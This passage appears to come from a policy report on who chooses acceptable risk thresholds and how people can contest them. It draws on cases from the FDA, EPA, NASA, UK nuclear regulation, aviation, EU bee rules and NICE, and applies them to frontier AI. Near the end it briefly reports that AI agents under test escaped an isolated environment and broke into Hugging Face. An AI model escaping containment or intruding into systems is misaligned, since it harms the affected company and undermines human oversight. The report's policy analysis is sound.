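### Other decisions to overrule reviewers

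The FDA's approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug from Biogen, raised a different problem, because the agency changed the standard after its outside advisers had voted. One of the drug's two main trials had succeeded and the other had failed. In November 2020, the FDA asked the advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. In June 2021, the agency granted accelerated approval instead, on the grounds that aducanumab clears amyloid from the brain. It had never asked the advisers to vote on whether clearing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients, and three of them resigned after the approval.

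The FDA published signed memos on aducanumab, including objections from its statisticians, so outsiders could see who had approved the change. But the agency adopted the new standard after its advisers had voted, so they had no chance to dispute it. Biogen stopped selling the drug in 2024. The US health department's inspector general later examined 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three (HHS OIG, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, 2025).

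Two heads of the FDA's centre for vaccines and gene therapies have since overruled reviewers in opposite directions. In June 2024, Peter Marks widened the approval of Elevidys, a Duchenne gene therapy also made by Sarepta, to include patients who could no longer walk, although its main trial had missed its primary goal. Two boys in this group died of liver failure in 2025, and that November the FDA restricted the treatment to patients who can walk.

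In May 2025, Marks's successor, Vinay Prasad, overruled staff and limited COVID-19 vaccines from Novavax and Moderna to people aged 65 and over and younger people with a condition that puts them at higher risk. Staff had wanted to approve the vaccines for a broader group. Prasad reasoned that severe COVID-19 had become rarer, so even rare side effects could outweigh the benefit for healthy people. Marks had accepted more uncertainty about whether a treatment worked, while Prasad accepted less about whether one was safe. Anyone can read both men's reasons to see why the agency's standard changed.

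### Explaining a departure from scientific advice

The US Clean Air Act has a routine procedure for a decision-maker to depart from expert advice. The administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on common air pollutants. These limits must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". A committee of seven outside advisers reviews the evidence and recommends a level. The administrator can propose a different level but must explain any important difference when publishing the proposal.

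A court can send the decision back if the explanation is inadequate. In 2006, EPA Administrator Stephen Johnson kept the annual limit for fine particles, which can travel deep into the lungs, at 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air, although the committee had recommended 13 to 14. A federal appeals court sent the limit back in 2009 because the EPA had not adequately explained why 15 would protect the public. The agency lowered it to 12 in 2012.

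By 2022, all the advisers agreed that 12 was too high, but they disagreed about what should replace it. The table shows, in micrograms per cubic metre, what they recommended and what Administrator Michael Regan chose in February 2024.

| Limit | Before 2024 | Majority of advisers | Minority of advisers | Regan's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual average | 12 | 8 to 10 | 10 to 11 | 9 |
| 24-hour average | 35 | 25 to 30 | Keep 35 | Keep 35 |

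More data could have narrowed the split over the annual limit, which was partly about how far to trust health studies at low levels of pollution. But researchers had not found a level below which fine particles are harmless. Any limit above zero therefore leaves some risk, and the size of an "adequate" margin is a value judgment that the law assigns to the administrator.

Regan sided with the majority on the annual limit but with the minority on the 24-hour limit, so he had to explain the second choice. He argued that areas that met the stricter annual limit would also have fewer short spikes in pollution. A critic can check that claim against air monitor data much more easily than they could check a bare statement that 35 is safe.

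The first of the rule's two weaknesses is that the administrator appoints the advisers. In 2019, most committee members saw no need to go below 12. Regan dismissed the whole committee in 2021 and appointed a new one, which reached the opposite conclusion. Some new research had appeared in the meantime, but the change of members makes it hard to tell how much the evidence mattered. The next administration dismissed the new committee in January 2025.

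The other weakness is that an agency can try to change a limit without issuing a new rule. In November 2025, the EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down the annual limit of 9, saying the agency had not done the full scientific review the law requires. If a court grants such a request, the old limit of 12 returns, and no administrator has to explain why 12 is safe enough when every adviser in 2022 thought it wasn't.

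### Accepting the risk of a shuttle launch

NASA asks people to sign for a risk as well as for a decision. It tightened its rules after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam from the fuel tank had punched a hole in the wing during launch. Investigators found that, while the shuttle was in orbit, managers had turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damage.

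NASA then gave senior engineers and safety officials a line of authority separate from the managers who run each programme. Under its current rules, an employee who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or file a formal dissent. If they dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons. They take this to the next level of management and, if necessary, up to NASA's administrator. Starting with the agreed facts is a simple way to find out whether a dispute is about the standard.

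Three parties have to sign off on a risk to human life. The independent technical officials must agree that the risk is acceptable, the people who will face it or their representatives must consent, and the programme manager must formally accept it. An AI developer could copy the first and third of these fairly easily. The second is much harder, because the public can't consent to the risk of an engineered pandemic the way astronauts can consent to a launch.

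The shuttle Discovery's STS-121 mission, in July 2006, tested NASA's willingness to record dissent. Engineers had removed some of the foam from the fuel tank, but 37 pieces called ice-frost ramps remained. Two of the roughly 20 senior officials who voted at the final review before launch voted no (Kestenbaum, 2006). They were the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor. Both also declined to concur when they signed the certificate of flight readiness, according to Spaceflight Now, which called STS-121 the first shuttle flight with a system formally rated an "unacceptable risk".

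NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quoted a propulsion group from three NASA centres that also considered the risk unacceptable. The group wrote that a catastrophe "could easily happen in the life of the program".

Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, approved the launch anyway and defended it in public. Part of his disagreement with the two officials was factual. He did not accept that the ramps posed a "probable/catastrophic" threat, the rating behind their objections, as Harwood (2006) reported in *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision*. He also argued in *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained* that falling foam would not kill the crew, because they would still reach orbit, where they could repair the shuttle or wait on the International Space Station for a rescue.

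O'Connor and Scolese agreed with Griffin about the crew. O'Connor told the Los Angeles Times that he considered the risk of losing the vehicle unacceptable, but not the risk of losing the astronauts. In a joint statement published by NASA (2006), they wrote that they wanted the ramps redesigned before the flight but believed the crew could return safely. Some news reports said they opposed the launch, and others said they did not. Both descriptions were fair, because one vote had to cover two risks. Separate votes on the vehicle and the crew would have made their position clear from the start.

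The remaining dispute was mostly about how much risk to the vehicle was worth taking. NASA planned to retire the shuttles in 2010 and still needed them to finish the space station. Griffin thought a delay would put pressure on every later flight. This was a choice about the agency's priorities, which an administrator is better placed to make than a foam specialist.

Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely, but that is little evidence of who was right. Even if the chance of losing the shuttle had been 1 in 50, which most people would consider alarming, the flight would have had a 98% chance of success. It makes more sense to judge Griffin on what he knew and how he reasoned, which is possible because he explained his decision publicly.

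### Does naming someone improve decisions?

None of these cases shows that naming the person who decides leads to better decisions. Woodcock and Marks both signed approvals that look weaker in light of later evidence, and we can't know what would have been decided if no one had been named. A more modest argument for naming is that it makes a decision easier to examine. Unger knew whose reasoning to attack, and the court that rejected the 2006 particle limit had an official explanation to assess.

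In a 1999 review of experiments, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more carefully when they expect to justify themselves, but only under certain conditions. It helps if they learn this before they form an opinion, don't know what their audience wants to hear, and expect questions about their reasoning as well as the result. People who have already committed to a position tend to look for arguments to defend it. Woodcock signed her reasons more than two months after she had announced her conclusion, and she knew what patients' families and her own staff each wanted. An organisation that wants a signature to encourage careful thinking would do better to ask for written reasoning before anyone commits to an answer.

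Naming one person can also encourage everyone else to avoid blame. Woodcock had settled the dispute in her own favour. Borio's review board could examine only the procedure, and Califf deferred to Woodcock. He later explained that he "didn't think a political appointee should be delving into individual product decisions", according to BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016). Pink Sheet reported that he also felt unqualified to make the decision. The board's and Califf's positions are both defensible, but the board had pointed out that no formal process, at any level, would give Unger's scientific arguments a substantive review.

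Officials who have to sign may also become too cautious. The public can find out who approved a drug that kills someone, but patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely know that it could have saved them. Despite this incentive, most of the officials described here took more risk than their advisers or staff recommended. That may only reflect which cases become famous, since a cautious leader who agrees with cautious staff creates no controversy and leaves no memo for outsiders to discuss.

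Political interference is a more serious concern. Unger received 2,792 emails urging approval of eteplirsen, and one reviewer told the board that the team was never sure whether it was discussing science, policy or politics. Califf's policy was to keep political appointees out of product decisions, and Woodcock was a career official, but this did not prevent the pressure. At the EPA, the law openly gives the decision to a political appointee. It is reasonable for an appointee to choose the margin of safety, since elected governments should have a say in how much risk the public bears. It would be much worse for an administrator to alter the advisers' findings about what the particles do.

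A signature is more useful when the record keeps the reviewers' assessment separate from the final decision. Griffin could overrule O'Connor and Scolese without asking them to change their rating. Woodcock, by contrast, told the board that she had wanted to persuade her reviewers to agree with her. If she had succeeded, the FDA would have published a unanimous file, and outsiders could not have known that the standard had been in dispute.

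Woodcock and Unger might have had less to argue about if somebody had defined the standard earlier. Woodcock complained to the board that the office responsible for new drugs had never issued clear guidance on how large an effect counts as "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", although she had long suggested it. Without that guidance, she and Unger had to argue about the threshold when they already knew how large eteplirsen's effect was.

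## Setting the acceptable level of risk in advance

An agency can avoid disputes like the one over eteplirsen by writing down the acceptable level of risk, or the smallest worthwhile benefit, before it sees the evidence, rather than judging each case as it comes.

Choosing the standard in advance protects against motivated reasoning, because an official who wants to approve a product can't quietly adjust the standard to fit the result. It also makes companies with similar results more likely to get similar answers. However, a rule set in advance may work badly in situations nobody foresaw, and judging case by case protects against that.

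The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, is a famous rule of that kind in American food law. It forbids any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. In 1977, after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats that ate large amounts of saccharin, the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener. Diabetics and dieters protested because saccharin was the only artificial sweetener on the US market, and Congress suspended the ban. Scientists later concluded that the tumours came from a process that doesn't occur in humans. Because the clause set the limit at zero, the FDA could not weigh how big the risk was or what people would lose by avoiding it.

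### Separating assessment from management

Disputes like this one led Congress to ask for a study of how federal agencies judge risk. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published it in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, usually called the Red Book. It distinguishes risk assessment, which estimates how likely and how serious a harm is, from risk management, which decides what to do about it in light of costs, law and politics. For a chemical, assessment has four steps:

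1. Hazard identification asks whether the chemical can cause the harm at all.
2. Dose-response assessment asks how the harm increases with the dose.
3. Exposure assessment asks how much of it people take in.
4. Risk characterisation combines these into an estimate of the risk.

The Council worried that officials who had already decided whether to regulate a chemical would adjust the risk estimate to fit their decision. It told agencies to keep risk assessment distinct from the decision to regulate, and to publish a written assessment before deciding. It rejected a proposal to move all assessment to a separate body, partly because assessors and regulators need to talk to each other.

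Critics objected that assessment already contains policy choices, which the Red Book had conceded. It identified about 50 points at which the evidence is insufficient and the assessor has to pick one of several plausible assumptions. To apply results from mice to people, for example, an assessor can scale the dose by body weight or by surface area. For a 30-gram mouse and a 70-kilogram person, scaling by surface area makes the chemical look about 13 times as dangerous. Whoever picks the method has therefore decided how cautious to be before a manager sees any number. The Council wanted agencies to make these choices in advance too, in written guidelines covering every chemical.

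Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the role of science in law and policy, took the criticism further in *The Fifth Branch* (1990). She argued that agencies and their advisers negotiate where science ends and policy begins, and that calling something "science" can protect it from challenge. Another complaint was that assessors answer only the question they are given. An assessor asked to estimate the cancer risk from one incinerator doesn't address whether the town needs an incinerator, or what happens to people who already live beside two others.

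The Council responded to such complaints in *Understanding Risk* (1996), which recommends alternating between analysis and deliberation. People who would live with a hazard help decide which harms to study. Analysts study them, everyone discusses the results, and the discussion may lead to more analysis. The agency still makes the final decision. Someone has to choose who takes part. The process is also slow and expensive, so the Council advised agencies to match the effort to the stakes.

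The two reports are easier to combine than their reputations suggest, because an agency can deliberate with the public about how much risk to accept and still record which numbers came from evidence and which were chosen.

### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

Britain's limits for nuclear risk grew out of a public inquiry. In the 1980s, Frank Layfield, a lawyer, spent two years hearing evidence about a planned reactor at Sizewell. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, then responsible for nuclear safety, publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. The agency published them in 1988 and revised them in 1992.

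*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a scheme in which a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. A risk in between is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable.

To set the upper limit, the Executive took 1 in 1,000 a year as roughly the most risk that workers in dangerous industries accepted, and reasoned that the public should face no more than a tenth of that. The factor of ten was a judgment, and because the Executive wrote it down, anyone can argue for a different one.

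"Reasonably practicable" is a legal test. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), where a miner died when an unsupported roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it. The employer can leave out a precaution only if the burden is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Suppose an extra pump would prevent an expected 0.1 deaths over a plant's life, and the government values preventing one death at £2 million. The pump's benefit is then £200,000. If the pump costs £500,000, an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. But if a cost is "grossly disproportionate" only when it is more than three times the benefit, the operator has to buy the pump. The courts have not fixed this multiple, so somebody has to choose both the multiple and the value of preventing a death.

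Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* describes how operators make this argument in a safety case and how the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now regulates the industry, judges each plant individually. Britain therefore fixes the outer limits in advance and leaves risks between them to case-by-case judgment. The United States relies more on numbers. Its nuclear regulator expects operators to show that the chance of serious damage to a reactor core is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year.

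US aviation rules say that a failure which would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely must be "extremely improbable". In guidance issued in 1988, the Federal Aviation Administration interpreted this as no more than one in a billion per flight hour. The usual derivation starts from the historical record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. If a design has around 100 possible catastrophic failures, and together they may be no more frequent than in the past, the limit for each one is

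(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The calculation starts from a value judgment that the past accident rate is tolerable. The rest is arithmetic and a rough guess about the number of failures.

Nobody can check such a limit by flying, because one aircraft would need about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours. Manufacturers instead calculate the risk from how often each part fails and what backups it has. The limit works only if they classify failures correctly. Boeing rated a malfunction of MCAS, an automatic flight-control system on the 737 MAX, as less than catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to respond quickly. The one-in-a-billion limit therefore didn't apply, and the company let the system depend on a single sensor. MCAS contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

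### How ministers chose a limit for honey bees

The EU separates risk assessment from risk management more strictly than the Red Book advised, since a separate agency, EFSA, does the assessment. In its work on pesticides and honey bees, EFSA needed a standard that nobody with authority had chosen.

EU law forbids pesticides with "unacceptable effects" but doesn't give a figure, and choosing one is outside EFSA's remit, as EFSA's *Bees and pesticides* explains. In 2013, EFSA published guidance based on a maximum 7% reduction in the size of a honey bee colony, which experts from the member states had agreed. National governments never approved the guidance. *European Countries "improve" bees' protection against pesticides by allowing important mortalities*, from the anti-pesticide campaign group PAN Europe, says the governments feared the guidance would take too many products off the market.

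On the next attempt, EFSA asked the politicians first. EFSA's *Review of the Guidance Document for the risk assessment for bees* (2020) offered them several ways to choose a limit. One based the limit on how large an effect a colony could suffer and still survive in the long run. Another based it on how much colony size varies naturally, so that a pesticide's effect would stay within that range. EFSA could simulate that variation, but it left the choice to the European Commission and the member states.

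In June 2021, the EU's health commissioner, Stella Kyriakides, proposed that pesticides should reduce the number of bees in a honey bee colony by no more than 10%. Most agriculture ministers agreed, including those from Spain, Poland and Ireland, according to Agence Europe's *Pesticides, EU Ministers support a specific protection goal for honey bees*. EFSA based its 2023 guidance on the 10% limit.

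In the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political support by Member States*, Kyriakides gave two reasons for the 10% limit. It was much stricter than the rules then in force, and it was realistic, because field studies could measure whether a pesticide met it. The number of test fields needed to detect an effect is proportional to the inverse square of its size, so a 7% limit needs about twice as many fields as a 10% limit ((10/7)² ≈ 2). Ministers therefore accepted more harm to bees partly because a smaller harm would be harder to detect. This is defensible, since a limit that nobody can check protects nothing, but it is a value judgement about how to balance harm to bees against the cost of testing, not a scientific finding.

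PAN Europe objected that the agreement would go on damaging pollinators. It directed the objection at the politicians, who had made the choice, rather than at EFSA's scientists. The process still left a gap, because governments could not agree on any limit for wild bees. EFSA's *Risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* records only that they agreed on the need for rigorous studies.

### The price of a year of healthy life

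The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether new medicines are worth their price to England's National Health Service (NHS). Its limit is on cost rather than danger, but it still determines which patients lose out, because money spent on one medicine can't be spent on treating others.

NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine length of life with quality of life. One QALY is a year in perfect health. A medicine that gives a patient four more years at half of full quality provides two QALYs. If it costs £50,000 more than existing care, its cost per QALY is £25,000.

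For more than 20 years, NICE generally considered a medicine good value if it cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. NICE had chosen this range itself, and the evidence for it was weak. In 2015, economists led by Karl Claxton estimated that the NHS could gain a QALY for about £13,000 by spending on its existing services. If so, when the NHS spends £30,000 to gain one QALY from a new medicine, other patients lose more than two.

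NICE's committees use the range as a guide rather than a binding rule. Since 2022, they have been able to multiply the QALYs gained by people with severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7. At the higher weight, a £30,000 limit is equivalent to a limit of £51,000. This allows for exceptional cases while fixing the size of the exception in advance.

NICE also wrote down its other values in *Social Value Judgements*, first published in 2005, which drew on the views of a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public. In it, NICE told committees, for instance, not to deny patients care because their own behaviour might have caused their illness. A shorter set of principles has since replaced it.

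Companies, patient groups and professional bodies that took part in an evaluation can appeal before NICE issues its final guidance. They have to show that NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or made a recommendation that is unreasonable given the evidence. The appeal panel can send the case back to the committee but can't approve the medicine itself. The courts can also intervene, as in 2008, when the Court of Appeal ruled that NICE had been unfair to the drug company Eisai by withholding a working copy of the economic model behind its guidance on an Alzheimer's drug. Neither route lets patients challenge the £30,000 threshold itself as too low or too high.

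### Who raised the threshold

In December 2025, the British government agreed to raise the range to £25,000–£35,000 as part of a deal with the United States. In return, US tariffs on British medicines would stay at zero, according to pharmaphorum's *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS*.

Ministers had no power to change the range when they made this promise. They proposed creating that power in *Changes to NICE regulations*, a Department of Health and Social Care consultation that opened on 9 December. The department argued that an elected government should set the threshold because it determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments, and that the government may take account of industrial policy and economic growth when setting it. NICE would keep control of its other methods, and ministers still could not tell it what to recommend about a particular medicine.

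The department received 203 responses, and 76% opposed its plan to free NICE from consulting the public on changes that ministers order. Its reply, also titled *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), says that NICE "could not meaningfully consult" on a number that is for the government to decide. On another question, 57% disagreed that the new power should be limited to the threshold. That figure is hard to interpret because many of these respondents wanted ministers to have no such power, while others, especially businesses, wanted them to have more.

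Ministers signed the new regulations on 2 March 2026 under powers in the Health and Social Care Act 2012. A House of Lords committee complained that the government had not explained the policy clearly enough. A joint committee of both houses reported an "unusual or unexpected use" of the 2012 powers. Members of both houses tabled motions against the regulations, but the motions lapsed when the session ended in April, according to the UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026). By then the regulations were in force and NICE was using the new range.

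The health secretary sets the threshold by direction to NICE, so it is clear who decides. NICE agrees that elected governments should decide overall spending in a tax-funded service. This improves on the earlier arrangement, in which an unelected body chose a range and never properly justified it.

The reasons for the new figures are much less clear. *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, asked whether any evidence supported them. The government put the cost of the deal at about £1 billion over its current spending period but refused to publish its full impact assessment. In September 2026, the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, to investigate. Two campaign groups have also challenged the change in court as unlawful (Just Treatment's *Resist Trump's NHS attack* (2026)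 is their appeal for funds).

The change has helped some patients. NICE cleared Enhertu, a breast cancer drug, in September after a two-year delay over its cost. The drug industry's trade body estimates that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). But Sally Gainsbury of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, says that spending on new branded medicines produces only half the health benefit of spending the same money on existing services. The patients who lose out are hard to identify, since nobody can tell whose operation was delayed because of Enhertu, but a published assessment would at least have estimated how many there are.

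### Should anyone fix numbers for frontier AI?

As in aviation, an AI developer or regulator can easily set the acceptable risk before testing a model, name whoever chose it, and publish the reasons. Aviation's numbers are harder to apply, because frontier AI lacks aviation's accident records and known failure rates, and a developer may release a much more capable model within months.

Koessler and colleagues give the main arguments for and against a numerical limit on risk. A limit makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it has found is acceptable, and helps it spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers. It can also keep a company from committing too early to particular safeguards, because it specifies the result and not the method. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a hard limit creates an incentive to produce low ones. A general-purpose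 model also has so many uses that its harms and benefits are difficult to add up.

As a compromise, they recommend that companies set risk limits, use them to work out capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds, with the risk limits as one consideration among several. This helps companies keep up with the speed of AI development, because a limit such as "no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an attack that kills 1,000 people" doesn't become outdated when models improve. When the capability threshold derived from it becomes outdated, for example because more people gain access or attackers find better tools, the limit gives the company a reason to revise the threshold and a direction in which to move it.

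Bad estimates also matter less when the limit falls outside their range. Suppose that experts' estimates of a model's yearly risk range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. Whichever estimate is used, the model fails a limit of 1 in a million and passes a limit of 1 in 50. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000, the verdict depends on which expert one believes. A company can prepare for that by deciding in advance whether the highest credible estimate or the middle one has to meet the limit, which is again a decision about the burden of proof.

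Gaming is harder to prevent. At Boeing, classifying a fault as less severe took it outside the strictest limit, so engineers did not need to falsify a failure rate. An AI developer could similarly lower its risk estimate by leaving a scenario out of its risk model or assuming that few people will attempt an attack. A precise limit would then make a weak estimate look rigorous. It would help if someone other than the developer made or checked the estimate, though outside experts also lack the data.

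The "reasonably practicable" test avoids some of this because it depends on whether another safeguard is worth its cost, not on an estimate of the total risk. A developer that declined to add a filter would have to show that the cost was grossly out of proportion to the danger it removed. But the developer would still need a rough idea of how much danger the filter removes, and a company in a close race might count every week of delay as an enormous cost. Britain's nuclear regulator doesn't rely on the test alone, because above the upper limit an operator can't justify the risk by the cost of reducing it.

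Any number chosen now will probably need to change, so the procedure for changing it should be chosen as carefully as the number. NICE kept the same cost-effectiveness range for two decades while prices rose, and ministers then replaced it in a few months as part of a trade deal. A developer could commit to reviewing its limits on fixed dates, publishing the reasons for each change, and never loosening a limit while a model that would benefit from the change is awaiting release.

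## The right to challenge a standard

People may think a limit is wrong even when an agency wrote it down in advance and a named official chose it. Whether the people it affects can contest it in practice depends on five questions:

1. Who may bring a challenge?
2. What information can they get?
3. Who hears the challenge, and are they independent of whoever chose the standard?
4. On what grounds can the challenge succeed?
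5. What remedy can the challenger win?

A bad answer to any one of these questions can make good answers to the others worthless. A family living beside a chemical plant may have the right to sue, but will probably lose if it can't see the emissions data. An appeal panel that can only make recommendations can hear everyone and still change nothing.

Consultation lets people comment, but the decision-maker can go ahead despite their objections, as British ministers did over NICE's threshold. Publishing a document helps only with the second question. Neither gives an objector anyone to appeal to, though both are useful, since an agency that explains itself and listens early will probably face fewer challenges later.

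### Can a fair procedure justify a disputed limit?

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin made the best-known argument that it can. They were writing about American health insurers, which in the 1990s were refusing to pay for some expensive treatments. People disagreed about whether to put the sickest patients first or help as many as possible, and no principle that everyone accepted could settle particular cases. In *Limits to Health Care* (1997), Daniels and Sabin argued that an insurer could still set limits legitimately if its procedure met four conditions. They called this "accountability for reasonableness":

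- publicity, meaning that the insurer publishes its decisions and the reasons for them;
- relevance, meaning that fair-minded people who want to cooperate would accept those reasons as relevant, even if they weigh them differently;
- revision and appeal, meaning that people can dispute a decision and the insurer can change it in light of new evidence or arguments;
- enforcement, meaning that somebody makes sure the insurer meets the other three conditions.

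A patient who loses under this procedure may still think the decision was wrong, but can see that the insurer had a reason other than saving money for its shareholders, and can come back with better evidence. The published decisions also form something like case law, so an insurer that treats two similar patients differently has to explain why.

Daniels and Sabin studied last-chance treatments for dying patients, including high-dose chemotherapy with a bone marrow transplant for advanced breast cancer, which many insurers considered experimental. In 1993, a California jury awarded about $89 million to the family of Nelene Fox, whose insurer had refused to pay for the treatment. Many insurers then began to cover it. From 1999, most trials found that patients lived no longer with it than with standard chemotherapy. The Fox family had a powerful way to challenge the refusal in court, but the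 jury had to decide a dispute between one woman and her insurer, not whether the evidence justified the treatment for everyone like her.

The main objection is that a procedure can't replace agreement on values. Somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant, and that decision can restart the original dispute. In *Beyond Accountability for Reasonableness* (2008), the philosopher Alex Friedman criticised the relevance condition. Fair-minded people could disagree, for example, about whether helping the drug industry is a relevant reason for NICE to pay more for medicines. An AI developer might similarly argue that it may accept more risk because a rival will release a dangerous model anyway, which some people would consider a relevant reason and others an excuse.

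The objection is right that a fair procedure doesn't prove a limit correct. But somebody usually has to set a limit before people agree on one, and the realistic alternative is often an unexplained limit that nobody can appeal. A more serious problem for AI is that Daniels and Sabin had in mind patients who share a budget, so a patient who is refused one treatment may benefit later from the money saved. People who bear the risk of an AI-assisted attack may get nothing in return from the company that accepted the risk for them, so they have less reason to accept its limit just because it followed a good process.

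### How courts review value judgments

Judges usually check whether an official had the legal authority to choose an acceptable level of risk, considered the right factors and gave adequate reasons. They rarely choose the level themselves. In two 1983 decisions, the US Supreme Court required agencies to show a rational connection between the facts and their choices, but told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

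The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987) shows how a court can require a value judgment without making it itself. The case, heard by all the judges of this federal appeals court, was about vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic. The gas can cause a rare liver cancer, and nobody had found a level of exposure that carried no risk. The Clean Air Act required the EPA's administrator to set a limit that protected public health with "an ample margin of safety".

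In 1976, the EPA based its limit on what the best available equipment could achieve. It proposed a stricter limit the next year but withdrew the proposal in 1985 because it thought the cost was out of proportion to the benefit. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. It argued that if no exposure was known to be safe, the only lawful limit was zero.

The court rejected both positions. The judges reasoned that "safe" doesn't mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. But they also held that the EPA had been wrong to consider cost and feasibility in deciding what was safe, according to ELR's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1987), a law reporter's summary. Travis and Hattemer-Frey (1988), in *Determining an acceptable level of risk*, describe the two-step process that the court set out instead:

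1. The administrator sets a "safe" level by looking only at health. This includes deciding "what risks are acceptable in the world in which we live".
2. The administrator can then set a stricter limit to allow for uncertainty, and may consider cost and feasibility in choosing how much stricter.

The court left the acceptable level of risk to the administrator. In a 1989 rule on benzene, another carcinogen, the EPA said it would generally accept a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person, and would try to keep as many people as possible below 1 in a million. The environmental group did not get the limit of zero it wanted, but its lawsuit led the agency to write down a risk acceptance criterion that others could dispute.

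The two steps are harder to separate than the court suggested. People accept the risk of driving largely because cars are useful, so it is odd to ask what risk is acceptable without considering the benefits of taking it. An administrator could also decide privately that a limit is too expensive and then call the existing risk "acceptable". Still, the administrator would have to defend that claim on health grounds, and a critic could compare the risk with those the agency accepts elsewhere.

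European Union judges also give officials discretion on technical questions, but require them to follow a careful procedure. The leading case is *Technische Universität München* (C-269/90, 1991). The university had imported a Japanese electron microscope and wanted an exemption from customs duty, which was available only if nobody in the European Community made an equivalent instrument. The Commission refused the exemption after a group of experts it consulted said that an equivalent existed.

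The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission needed a "power of appraisal" for such complex technical questions. According to the case summary on Lexploria, a legal research site, the court considered procedural rights fundamentally important because the Commission had that power. The Commission had to examine every relevant aspect of the case carefully and impartially, let the university make its views known, and give adequate reasons. The court found that the Commission had done none of these. There was no evidence, for example, that the group's members knew enough about the fields in which the university would use the microscope, or that they had asked anyone who did.

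A later case applied similar reasoning to a choice about risk. In 1998, the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic farmers used to make animals grow faster, although its scientific advisers had found no immediate risk to people. Pfizer, the manufacturer, sued and lost. In 2002, the EU's Court of First Instance held that political institutions must decide how much risk society will accept, because scientific expertise alone doesn't entitle anyone to exercise public authority. But if the institutions depart from their advisers' view of the science, they must give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

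A challenger who wins such a case often gets only a new decision, and the official may reach the same result with a better explanation. The EPA, however, lowered its fine-particle limit after a court sent the limit back for reconsideration. These duties also apply mainly to public bodies, so nobody can ask a court to cancel Anthropic's mark of 1.8 critical failures merely because the company explained it badly.

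### Access to the text of a standard

Nobody can challenge a standard effectively without reading it, but many technical standards are available only for purchase. In the EU, private standards bodies write "harmonised standards" at the Commission's request. The law presumes that a product which meets one meets the legal requirements the standard covers, so companies have a strong reason to follow it.

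In 2018, two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards. Three covered toy safety, including chemistry sets, and the fourth covered testing for nickel. The Commission refused because the standards bodies held copyright and earned money from sales. A lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021.

In March 2024, the Court of Justice reversed that decision (*Public.Resource.Org*, C-588/21 P). It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people may need to read them to check whether a product complies. The public interest in access therefore outweighed the commercial interest in secrecy. The court did not decide whether copyright could protect the standards.

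Standards bodies objected to free access because sales help pay for their work. The lost income matters, but governments or the companies that benefit from standards could replace it. Access also has limited value if the document includes a test and a pass mark but not who chose the mark or what they rejected. A parent who reads a toy standard can check whether a chemistry set complies, but may not know why the committee thought its limit was strict enough.

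The judgment concerned documents that the Commission held and that had legal effects, so it doesn't give the public a right to see a company's internal safety thresholds. It is more relevant to AI where lawmakers rely on standards bodies to fill in the details of a legal duty.

### The 2026 challenges to AI developers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This incident and others that came to light afterwards led to several legal challenges. Three of them show how much a challenge depends on who brings it and on what grounds.

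| | California's suit | The nonprofits' suit | The federal inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is challenging? | The state attorney general, Rob Bonta | Four advocacy groups | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| Whom? | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Anthropic and OpenAI, with more to follow |
| With what information? | Subpoenas, public reports | Public statements and news reports | Compulsory demands for documents and testimony |
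| Before whom? | San Francisco Superior Court | San Francisco Superior Court | The FTC, which could later bring a case |
| On what grounds? | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Unfair competition | Unfair or deceptive practices |
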